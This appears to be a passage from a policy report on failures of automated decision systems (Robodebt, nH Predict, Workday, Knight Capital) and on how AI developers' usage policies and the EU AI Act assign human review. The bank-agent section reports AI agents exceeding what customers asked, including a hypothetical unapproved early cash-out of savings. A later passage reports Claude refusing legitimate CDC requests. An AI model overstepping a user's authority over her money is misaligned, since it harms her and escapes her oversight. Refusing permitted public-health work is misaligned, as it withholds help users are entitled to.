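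The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, set up in August 2022, found that the government's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission made 57 recommendations in July 2023, including the creation of a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. It also referred people for civil and criminal action, naming them only in a sealed chapter, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

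### When an insurer stops paying for care

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan. After a serious illness or injury, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer can decide partway through the stay to stop paying. The patient then has to leave or pay the bill herself.

UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over the tool. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family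 paid for nearly a year more, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits, based on medical records, that Lokken had the fractures, and admits that it did not cover his care after the denial, but the parties dispute who or what made the decision to deny coverage.

| Question | What the families allege | What is on record |
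|---|---|---|
| Who decided to stop paying? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | UnitedHealth denies this, and the court has not ruled on it |
| Could staff depart from the estimate? | Only at the risk of losing their jobs | UnitedHealth denies the allegation; the court has ordered it to produce records on staff incentives |
| How often was the decision wrong? | Appeals reversed over 90% of denials | UnitedHealth denies the allegation, and nobody has published an error rate for the tool |
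| Did winning an appeal help? | UnitedHealth soon issued another denial | UnitedHealth denies this |

The allegations come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The court had to treat them as true because the case was at an early stage. The judge also recorded that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. A year later, according to the same court's *Order* (2026), the company argued more narrowly that it had not used the tool before July 2019, that naviHealth did not use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care, and that the company did not use it to make coverage decisions.

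The 2025 ruling left only two of the families' seven claims, because federal Medicare law overrode the rest. Both surviving claims depend on the insurance documents, in which UnitedHealthcare said that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The lawsuit is therefore now about workflow, specifically whether nH Predict's estimates replaced the doctors' decisions. The families could win or lose regardless of how accurate those estimates were.

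The court's March 2026 order makes it less likely that the case will establish how accurate the tool is. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid its care coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. It does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines.

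In its latest ruling, the September 1 *Minute Entry* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until October 14 to name their experts. The court has not yet allowed the families to represent other patients as a class. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to request this and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may move because the judge asked both sides in September to propose changes to the timetable.

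The 90% figure often mistaken for nH Predict's error rate is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if the other 9,980 denials were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some may be too frail to do so.

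Government figures on admissions to skilled nursing facilities have the same limitation. In July, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about findings by the health department's inspector general. In June 2024, the insurer denied 12.9% of requests for admission and reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. These figures cover admissions, whereas the lawsuit is about ending a stay. Such a high reversal rate still suggests that the first review was poor, whether or not software was involved.

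The senators also note that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. But the purchase brought new staff and procedures along with the tool, so the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Insurers also appear to deny many requests without nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, a much larger share than for these facilities, though the company says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation. Sixteen smaller insurers denied 41% of such requests on average.

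Families suing UnitedHealthcare allege that they had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The judge let them sue before they had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, partly because a later refund cannot restore the health of someone who left a facility too soon.

### Applicants who never reach the employer

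Workday sells software that companies use to process job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's AI features score, sort and screen candidates in ways that disadvantage people aged 40 and over. They attribute this to biases the software picked up from employers and to flaws in its training data. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some employers can turn these features on or off, so both Workday and its customers may have been able to prevent any harm.

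The judge had already found it plausible that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. The standard at this stage is low, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), though headlines made the ruling sound like a verdict. Mobley only had to show that the other applicants were in a similar enough position to receive notice of the case. After both sides exchange evidence, employers typically ask the court to break up the group, and the judge then examines that similarity more closely.

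Workday speculated that "hundreds of millions" of people might be eligible to join the lawsuit over AI hiring software. Some of those people may have been hired. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Anyone who had applied through Workday's platform at age 40 or over since September 24, 2020 could join until March 7, 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

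The case could still end without a decision on whether the software treats older applicants worse. Mobley's age claim relies on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not give job applicants this protection. Two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way, while the California court took the opposite view in 2017. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, but an executive order of April 2025 told the agency to stop using the theory in enforcement. The rulings up to early 2026 concern who may sue and on what grounds, and none finds that Workday discriminated.

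There is no reliable figure for the harm, partly because a single employer would struggle to detect it. Suppose a company receives 100 applications from people under 40 and 100 from older people, and the software passes 30% of the younger group and 25% of the older. That gap could easily be due to chance. If the same gap appeared among 100,000 applicants in each group, chance could not plausibly explain it. Only the vendor, or a court that obtains its records, can pool enough applications to see the pattern. Even then, the two groups might differ in experience or in the jobs they applied for, so an investigator would need to compare similar applicants for similar jobs.

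### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares and used a program called SMARS to fill customers' orders. SMARS could split an order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

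The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code that reused its old activation signal, but a technician forgot to update one of the eight servers. On August 1, seven servers handled the signal correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which didn't stop because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

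Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

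The SEC identified a missing safeguard at almost every step:

| When | What happened | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved Power Peg's counter | A rule to retest unused code after changing it |
| July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A check by a second technician |
| August 1, before trading opened | The system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error | A process for treating such messages as alerts |
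| After trading opened | SMARS sent millions of unwanted orders | A comparison of orders going out with orders coming in, and an automatic stop at a financial limit |
| During the 45 minutes | Staff tried to repair the program while it was trading | Guidance on when to disconnect it from the market |

The missing automatic stop was probably the most expensive gap. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped SMARS from trading past it. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too quickly for any person to react. The people watching had a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

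Human intervention made the problem worse. In one attempt to fix it, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. They were skilled and understood the system better than most reviewers understand an AI model, but they were guessing at the cause while losses mounted.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could also send bad orders.

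The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then, its parent company had combined with a rival, GETCO.

### AI agents in customers' bank accounts

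In October 2026, Axios reported that AI agents were getting into customers' accounts at large US banks and seemed to be doing more than the customers had asked. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, an opinion column about the report, says that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley are taking steps to protect customers, but that there is no confirmed epidemic of agents emptying savings accounts. These reports are much weaker evidence than a regulator's order and give no basis for estimating how many customers have lost money.

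The concern is plausible, though. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, another opinion piece, warns that an agent can create problems by taking an unexpected step towards its goal, and that these can compound if it keeps working inside a bank's systems. For example, an agent asked to keep a customer's checking account above $500 might do so by cashing in a savings certificate early, without her approval, and incur a penalty. The closest documented case is Operator's unrequested purchase, described earlier, which happened outside a bank.

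When a customer gives an AI agent her bank password, neither she nor the bank has enough information to notice in time that the agent has gone beyond what she asked. The bank sees a valid login but doesn't know what she told the agent to do, and she may not see each step it takes.

Banks could deal with much of this by giving agents their own type of login. This login could let agents read balances and prepare payments, but require the customer to confirm in the bank's own app any new payee, large transfer or early account closure. Customers would have to find this convenient enough to use. If a bank banned agents, some customers would probably keep sharing their passwords with them, and the bank would find it harder to tell the agent from the customer.

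### Volume, detection and reversal

Most of the quantities in the expected-harm formula are missing from the public record of these cases.

| Case | Decisions | Error rate | Caught in time? | Reversed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over 400,000 people with unlawful debts | Unknown overall; high for people with uneven pay | No, despite years of criticism | Tribunals overturned some debts | About A$4,000 per person, plus severe distress |
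| nH Predict | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Usually on appeal, but allegedly few appeal | Allegedly up to $70,000 for the plaintiffs |
| Workday | Perhaps hundreds of millions of applicants | Unknown | Hard for applicants or a single employer | Unlikely once someone else has the job | Unknown |
| Knight Capital | 212 orders, over 4 million trades | Nearly all the trades were unwanted | No, despite 97 emails | No, Knight bore the loss | Over $460 million |
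| Bank agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the action | Unknown |

Knight's losses are the easiest to total because the company bore them itself and had to record them in its accounts. In the other cases, the harm falls mainly on patients, applicants or customers, so the organization has less reason to measure it. Liability rules can change that incentive.

The table also shows that recommending more human review is too simple. In Robodebt, people had years to act and already knew what was wrong, so the scheme needed someone with the duty to stop it. Knight's staff wanted to stop the losses but couldn't act quickly enough, so the firm needed software that would halt trading automatically. A hospital, bank or insurer should therefore consider how quickly an error would do damage before deciding whether its main safeguard should be a person or an automatic limit.

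Robodebt's error was large because the government applied one bad rule to many people, whereas Knight's system turned a few hundred orders into millions of trades by repeating them. Counting only the cases that enter a workflow would have greatly understated Knight's exposure. A firm that uses agents should also limit how many actions a single request can trigger.

### Where a better model would have helped

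No model could have made Robodebt's averaging accurate. Two people can earn the same amount in a year but be entitled to different benefits because one earned it evenly and the other earned it all in six months. Any method that uses only the annual total gives both the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one. A modern language model could have read payslips and bank statements cheaply enough for the government to check what people earned each fortnight, but only if the government had first decided to collect those documents.

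Knight had no model to improve either, but a capable AI system reviewing its software changes might have noticed the outdated server or the untested code. Today's models are good enough at coding to make this a realistic safeguard. The AI system would have filled the role of the second technician that Knight lacked. A better model would catch more errors in that role, so its ability matters even when no model makes the original decision.

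A more accurate version of nH Predict would probably help some patients, but how much depends on how staff use its estimates. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, and no model could predict an individual's recovery that precisely. If the target applied to the average of many patients, staff could let one patient stay longer than predicted only by shortening other patients' stays. Estimates that were right on average would still be too low for many patients, and treating them as limits would cut those patients' care short.

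If the claims against Workday are true, a more accurate model could make the discrimination worse. A model trained on past hiring decisions will reproduce any preference for younger applicants in them, and a more accurate one will reproduce it more closely. The remedy would be to have the model predict something else, such as job performance, and then to check its effects on older applicants. The check would still be needed because performance ratings can be biased too.

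Of the cases in this section, a better model would most clearly help AI agents with access to bank accounts. An agent that understood a customer's request and asked when it was unsure would cause fewer problems, even with broad access to her money. Tight permissions would still limit the damage from its remaining mistakes. Banking is therefore the best example here of a risk that comes from both the model and its deployment, though it is also the least documented.

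### What bad cases leave out

These cases show that a bad workflow can do enormous harm without an advanced model, but they aren't evidence that deployment usually matters more than the model. Robodebt and Knight used no AI model, so neither could have shown that one was to blame. The contested uses of nH Predict and Workday's software go back to 2019 and 2020, before companies began to use general-purpose language models for such work. The cases therefore can't establish how often advanced models cause harm in good workflows.

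People also investigate cases because something went badly wrong. Power Peg sat unused on Knight's servers for nine years before the accident, and other brokers may have had similar code that never caused a loss. The SEC was probably right that a check by a second technician could have prevented the accident. But its order doesn't include how many firms skipped that check without an accident, or had one despite the check, so a firm can't use the order to estimate how much the check would reduce its risk.

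Accounts of these failures usually omit the total number of decisions, which is needed to judge how common the errors are. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for advance approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Those reversals, just over 300,000, were about 0.6% of all decisions. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, wrongful denials would make up a little over 6% of decisions. The true figure could be anywhere in between, and these decisions include many made without AI.

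The two senators have asked UnitedHealthcare for some of the missing numbers, including how many patients received notices ending their coverage in skilled nursing facilities, how many appealed, and how many received another notice after winning. The answers would show how many decisions there were and how often appeals reversed them, but not how many of the other patients lost care they needed. To estimate that, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all the decisions, appealed or not, without seeing the model's estimate. The inspector general has already reviewed individual claims that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied, and found that traditional Medicare would have approved some of those for post-acute care. A similar review that also recorded what the model recommended and what the insurer's doctor changed would show how often the model and the doctor were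 each wrong.

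## What AI developers require of their customers

An insurer that builds its claims system on another company's model has to accept that company's usage policy. Usage policies ban uses such as fraud and malware, but the largest developers now also use them to set rules for workflows, including who has to check an output and when a customer has to tell people that it used AI. The policies are good evidence of how developers want to divide responsibility with deployers, but not of what deployers do, because a customer can accept a policy and then ignore it.

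### Anthropic's rules for high-risk recommendations

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats recommendations about a person as high-risk in eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and disputes. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such policies.

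In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendation before the customer acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to judge the output, a license if the law requires one for the work, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer also remains responsible for the output's accuracy. The customer must tell the person affected that it used AI, but doesn't have to name Claude.

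The insurance rules cover both the outcome of a claim and judgements of medical necessity, so they would apply to the pneumonia patient's denial. Neither a clerk without medical training nor a nurse without the power to overrule the software could approve the denial. But Anthropic doesn't set a minimum review time for each file or require the insurer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so the insurer decides whether eight minutes is enough for a meaningful review.

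Anthropic treats criminal justice more strictly. Customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, how to sentence them or when to release them, even if a person carefully reviews the result.

The rules for physical equipment rely less on reviewing each output. If Claude controls a vehicle or a drug pump without a person approving each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce any limits on speed, force or dose. For example, a pump limited to 5 ml an hour would stay within that limit even if Claude set it to 50 ml an hour.

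Knight Capital's trading software lacked this kind of independent limit, yet Anthropic has no equivalent rule for financial losses. Its high-risk requirements protect individuals, so a firm can comply with them while letting an agent trade on the firm's own account without an automatic cap on losses. This looks like a gap, since an agent can lose money faster than a person can react.

### Decisions and tasks that need no review

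Where the law allows, customers can make some decisions without human review if the outcome is wholly favorable to the individual. They can automatically pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, admit someone to a healthcare program, or grant or continue a public benefit. A qualified person must still review a partial approval, such as an insurer's decision to pay for only one of a patient's four nights in hospital.

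Anthropic describes the requirements as protection for individuals, and a patient whose insurer pays in full has little need for that protection. Exempting full approvals from review also saves time. At eight minutes each, checking all 4,000 daily claims would take the insurer's reviewers about 533 hours, while checking only the 400 possible denials would take about 53. With the same staff, the insurer could spend ten times as long on each possible denial.

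The exception doesn't cover approving a loan, hiring an applicant or accepting a tenant. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but these decisions are less clearly harmless. A borrower may be unable to repay the loan, and hiring one applicant usually means rejecting another.

The requirements also exclude some supporting tasks, and two of these exclusions matter a great deal for the failures described earlier. The first covers internal summaries, research and drafts that aren't the final recommendation. If the insurer's nurse reads Claude's summary and then makes the decision herself, Anthropic doesn't require anyone to check the summary or tell the patient about it. But a summary that leaves out the note about the patient's oxygen level could still cause a mistaken denial.

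The second exclusion covers fixed rules and formulas that Claude applies without judging the individual. Robodebt's averaging was such a formula, so if a government had used Claude to run it, Anthropic's policy would apparently not have required a person to review any of the debts. The exclusion makes sense if the policy is meant to control the risk that Claude's own judgement adds, because a bad formula is the deployer's mistake. It also means that complying with the policy would not have prevented one of the worst known failures of automated decision-making.

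### How the scope changed

Anthropic has narrowed the range of customers these requirements cover. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) introduced them for uses with significant consequences for individuals, such as healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In August 2025, its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that they applied only when the model's outputs were "consumer-facing", not to dealings between businesses.

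Under the 2025 wording, an insurer could argue that a recommendation shown only to its own nurses was exempt, even if it led them to deny a claim. That left out many decisions in which the people affected never see the AI system. The 2026 version covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, whoever reads it first. ConductAtlas detected the change in October, so some customers may have had only weeks to find reviewers and rewrite their letters.

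### OpenAI's "high-stakes actions"

OpenAI's rule is shorter and leaves more to interpretation. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers any step, including a decision, transaction or submission, that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similarly important interests. OpenAI lists twelve areas as examples, including insurance, credit, employment and migration.

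The previous version, in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 2025, referred to "high-stakes decisions". OpenAI describes the change as a clarification, but it matters for agents. In the earlier example of an agent that cashes in a savings certificate to keep a customer's balance up, the deployer could have argued under the old wording that the customer made the decision and the agent only carried it out. The new wording covers the transaction itself if its effect on her is material. OpenAI doesn't specify how large a loss counts as material.

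| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to review? | A qualified person with authority to change the result | A person, with no stated qualifications |
| Must the affected person know about the AI? | Yes | No general requirement |
| Can the insurer pay claims automatically? | Yes, where the law allows | Apparently not, if the payment matters to the patient |
| Do internal summaries need review? | No, unless they are the final recommendation | Not addressed |

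OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when a customer offers the public tailored advice that needs a license, such as legal advice. For other decisions, its rule is less strict about who does the review but makes no exception for favorable decisions. The insurer in the earlier example, which pays 3,600 claims a day without review, would comply with Anthropic's policy but might breach OpenAI's. If it split its claims between the two companies' models, it would need either two workflows or one that satisfied both policies.

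Google's rules on prohibited uses, as revised in December 2024, similarly restrict automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and insurance. Google requires human supervision, which could mean watching a system as it runs rather than approving each result.

### Whether a developer would notice a breach

OpenAI used to review its customers' applications. According to its record of policy changes, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications that November. It switched to looking for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. This meant that OpenAI no longer routinely saw a description of a workflow before people started to use it, though checking every application by hand would hardly be practical now. It still requires prior approval for national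 security and law enforcement uses, and for platforms that resell access to its models.

Monitoring can show a developer what a customer asks and how the model responds, but usually not what the customer does next. An insurer that reviews every denial and one that reviews none could send Claude the same files and get the same recommendations, and the difference would appear only in the insurers' own software. In its study of agents, Anthropic could not tell whether people later checked actions in the customer's own systems.

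Agents can leave more evidence of whether a person reviewed a decision. If Claude itself uses a tool to send an insurer's denial letters, Anthropic might see that a letter went out two seconds after the recommendation, too soon for anyone to have read the file. The insurer could hide this, deliberately or not, by having a separate program send the letters.

A developer could learn more by asking customers how often their reviewers change a recommendation. If 4% of the model's recommended denials are wrong, 10,000 of them would include about 400 errors, and doctors who changed none of the 10,000 could hardly be reviewing them properly. Neither policy requires customers to keep or share such figures.

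Anthropic may warn customers who break its policy, or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI's customers can also lose access but may appeal. Neither policy gives figures on how often the company has acted against a customer for skipping human review. Anthropic's 2025 update instead refers to a report on malicious uses of Claude. Malicious use is easier for a developer to find than skipped review, because a request for malware can reveal its purpose, while a request to assess a claim looks the same whether or not a person reviews the answer. Developers also have a commercial reason not to question large customers too closely.

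Contracts can also clarify who is responsible when something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT is "solely responsible" to OpenAI for its configuration and output. This puts responsibility on the party that knows the workflow best, although only OpenAI can correct a fault in the underlying model.

Even full compliance would not guarantee that reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan who saw planted mistakes met all of Anthropic's stated conditions for a reviewer. They were qualified, had training in AI and were free to reject its advice, but they still scored 14 points lower than those who received sound advice. A rule based on results would instead require the deployer to test its reviewers with known errors, and to add staff or change the process if they missed too many.

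### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. The developer then can't see what users ask or cut them off, but it can still attach a license to the download. Meta's 2024 terms for its Llama 3 models, for example, ban the unlicensed practice of medicine or law and discrimination in credit, housing and employment, but don't require a person to review automated decisions. Meta could take a user who broke those terms to court, but only if it learned of the violation.

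An insurer that found Anthropic's review requirements too expensive could therefore switch to an open-weight model. That model might be less accurate, and the workflow would include less review, so risk could increase for both reasons. Only the law would impose the same duties on the insurer whichever model it chose.

Running a model on its own computers can also help a careful deployer. Nobody can change the model without the deployer's knowledge, so a supplier's update cannot make a catch rate measured in January outdated by March. A hospital could keep the same model for years and replace it only after testing the new one on its own files.

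### What developers test and what they leave to contract

For some of the dangers that safety frameworks cover, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, Anthropic does more than set rules. It tests the model's abilities before release, blocks some requests as they arrive, and lets customers with legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for looser restrictions. To prevent wrongly denied insurance claims, however, it relies mostly on the customer's promise to have someone review the decisions.

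Some of this difference is justified. A developer can test in its own laboratory whether a model gives expert help with a weapon, but to find out how many wrong denials reach patients, it would need the insurer's files, cut-offs and staff. The system cards that developers publish with new models report on behavior that matters in many workflows, such as how well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in a document, but they cannot report how often a particular insurer's nurses catch wrong denials.

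Developers could measure more than they do. Anthropic has named eleven high-risk areas, so it could publish how often Claude makes a wrong recommendation in each one, both when the case file is complete and when a page is missing. An insurer could use those figures to decide how much review it needs, then measure for itself whatever they don't cover.

Technical blocks also have problems, because they operate with little information about who is asking. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A question about a dangerous disease can come from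 someone trying to stop an outbreak or to start one, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about phishing emails.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The court described the refusals in a case about a much larger disagreement, in which the customer openly rejected the developer's restrictions. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used the model, and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

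In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first objection is about the model's ability and might disappear as models improve, but the second would apply even to a model that never made a mistake and could become more pressing as models get better.

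The government's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would not hold "any veto power" over the department. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, said the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This is a reasonable concern for any deployer that depends on a supplier, especially one whose soldiers could be in danger if the supplier objected during an operation.

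Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to agree, and it refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a later memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

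Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under two laws, and the results so far conflict. On August 27, the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to give it a fair chance to respond first. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no hidden access to the military's copies. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

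On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. The majority held that this law covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but the judges noted that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and warned that the next supplier would face the same threat.

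On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. While the case was still in court, the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other models, and in September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it would soon finish.

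The dispute shows how weak a usage policy can be against a customer with other suppliers. Anthropic could refuse to sign, but it couldn't stop the department from using a competitor's model for the same purposes. An insurer can also switch to another developer, though it can't declare one a national security risk. Requirements that only one developer imposes may therefore move a risky use to another model without preventing it.

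The appeals court's point about training also applies to ordinary deployers, whatever the outcome of the case. A developer that can't see a customer's workflow still affects it with every new version of its model. If an update made Claude slightly more likely to recommend denial, an insurer that handles 4,000 claims a day could wrongly deny many patients' claims before anyone noticed.

### OpenAI's principles for national security

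OpenAI sets limits for government customers in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions or the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. It argues that democratic institutions, rather than a small group of private companies, should decide how governments use AI. It also argues that democracies need access to powerful models because authoritarian states may develop or obtain them.

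OpenAI's rule on force doesn't require a person to approve each action. People may decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints. This could allow the human-on-the-loop system described earlier, in which people set the limits and watch. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare altogether. How much the two companies' terms differ in practice depends on how narrowly people set those limits, since permission to attack one type of vehicle in one valley for an hour allows far less than permission to attack it anywhere for a month.

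OpenAI is stricter about decisions on individuals. It won't support a system that automatically decides that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, detention or surveillance, or that denies a person essential services. In the principles, OpenAI is also more realistic about human review than in its general usage policy. It acknowledges that reviewers may defer to the system, lack the time to assess its output or be unable to understand it, and it requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". OpenAI says it will consider whether a system allows real judgment at the moment of decision. The same test would be useful for an insurer's denials, for which OpenAI's usage policy requires only "human review".

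OpenAI accepts that its view of sensitive government work may be limited, as Anthropic's was. It therefore wants government officials with the authority, expertise and access to oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs or automated misuse detection where the risk justifies them. It plans to build precedents from individual cases, but promises to share them only within the company. Outsiders will hear about any resulting changes to the principles, but may never learn which uses OpenAI approved or refused.

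## What regulators require of firms that use AI

A firm can avoid a developer's usage policy by switching models, but it remains subject to the law whichever model it uses. Most of the rules depend on what a firm uses AI for, although the European Union (EU) also places duties on the companies that build the most capable models. The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its duties on deployers don't apply yet. US guidance on bank models and a new set of international practices for financial firms are voluntary.

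### The two tracks of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications, judging whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life or health insurance, and helping a public authority grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The list is based on how a system is used rather than how capable it is, so it covers a fairly simple machine-learning model that a bank uses to score loan applicants, but not a far more capable language model that the bank uses only to translate a staff newsletter.

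A deployer of a listed system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system's performance, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Public bodies, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, must also assess how a system could affect people's rights before using it.

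One of these duties addresses missing information. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank that gave its model only half of each applicant's records to save money would have trouble defending that choice. The Act is weaker on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. It requires the supplier to design the system so that its overseers can remain aware of this tendency, but the trained doctors in Pakistan were misled by bad advice even though they were aware of the risk.

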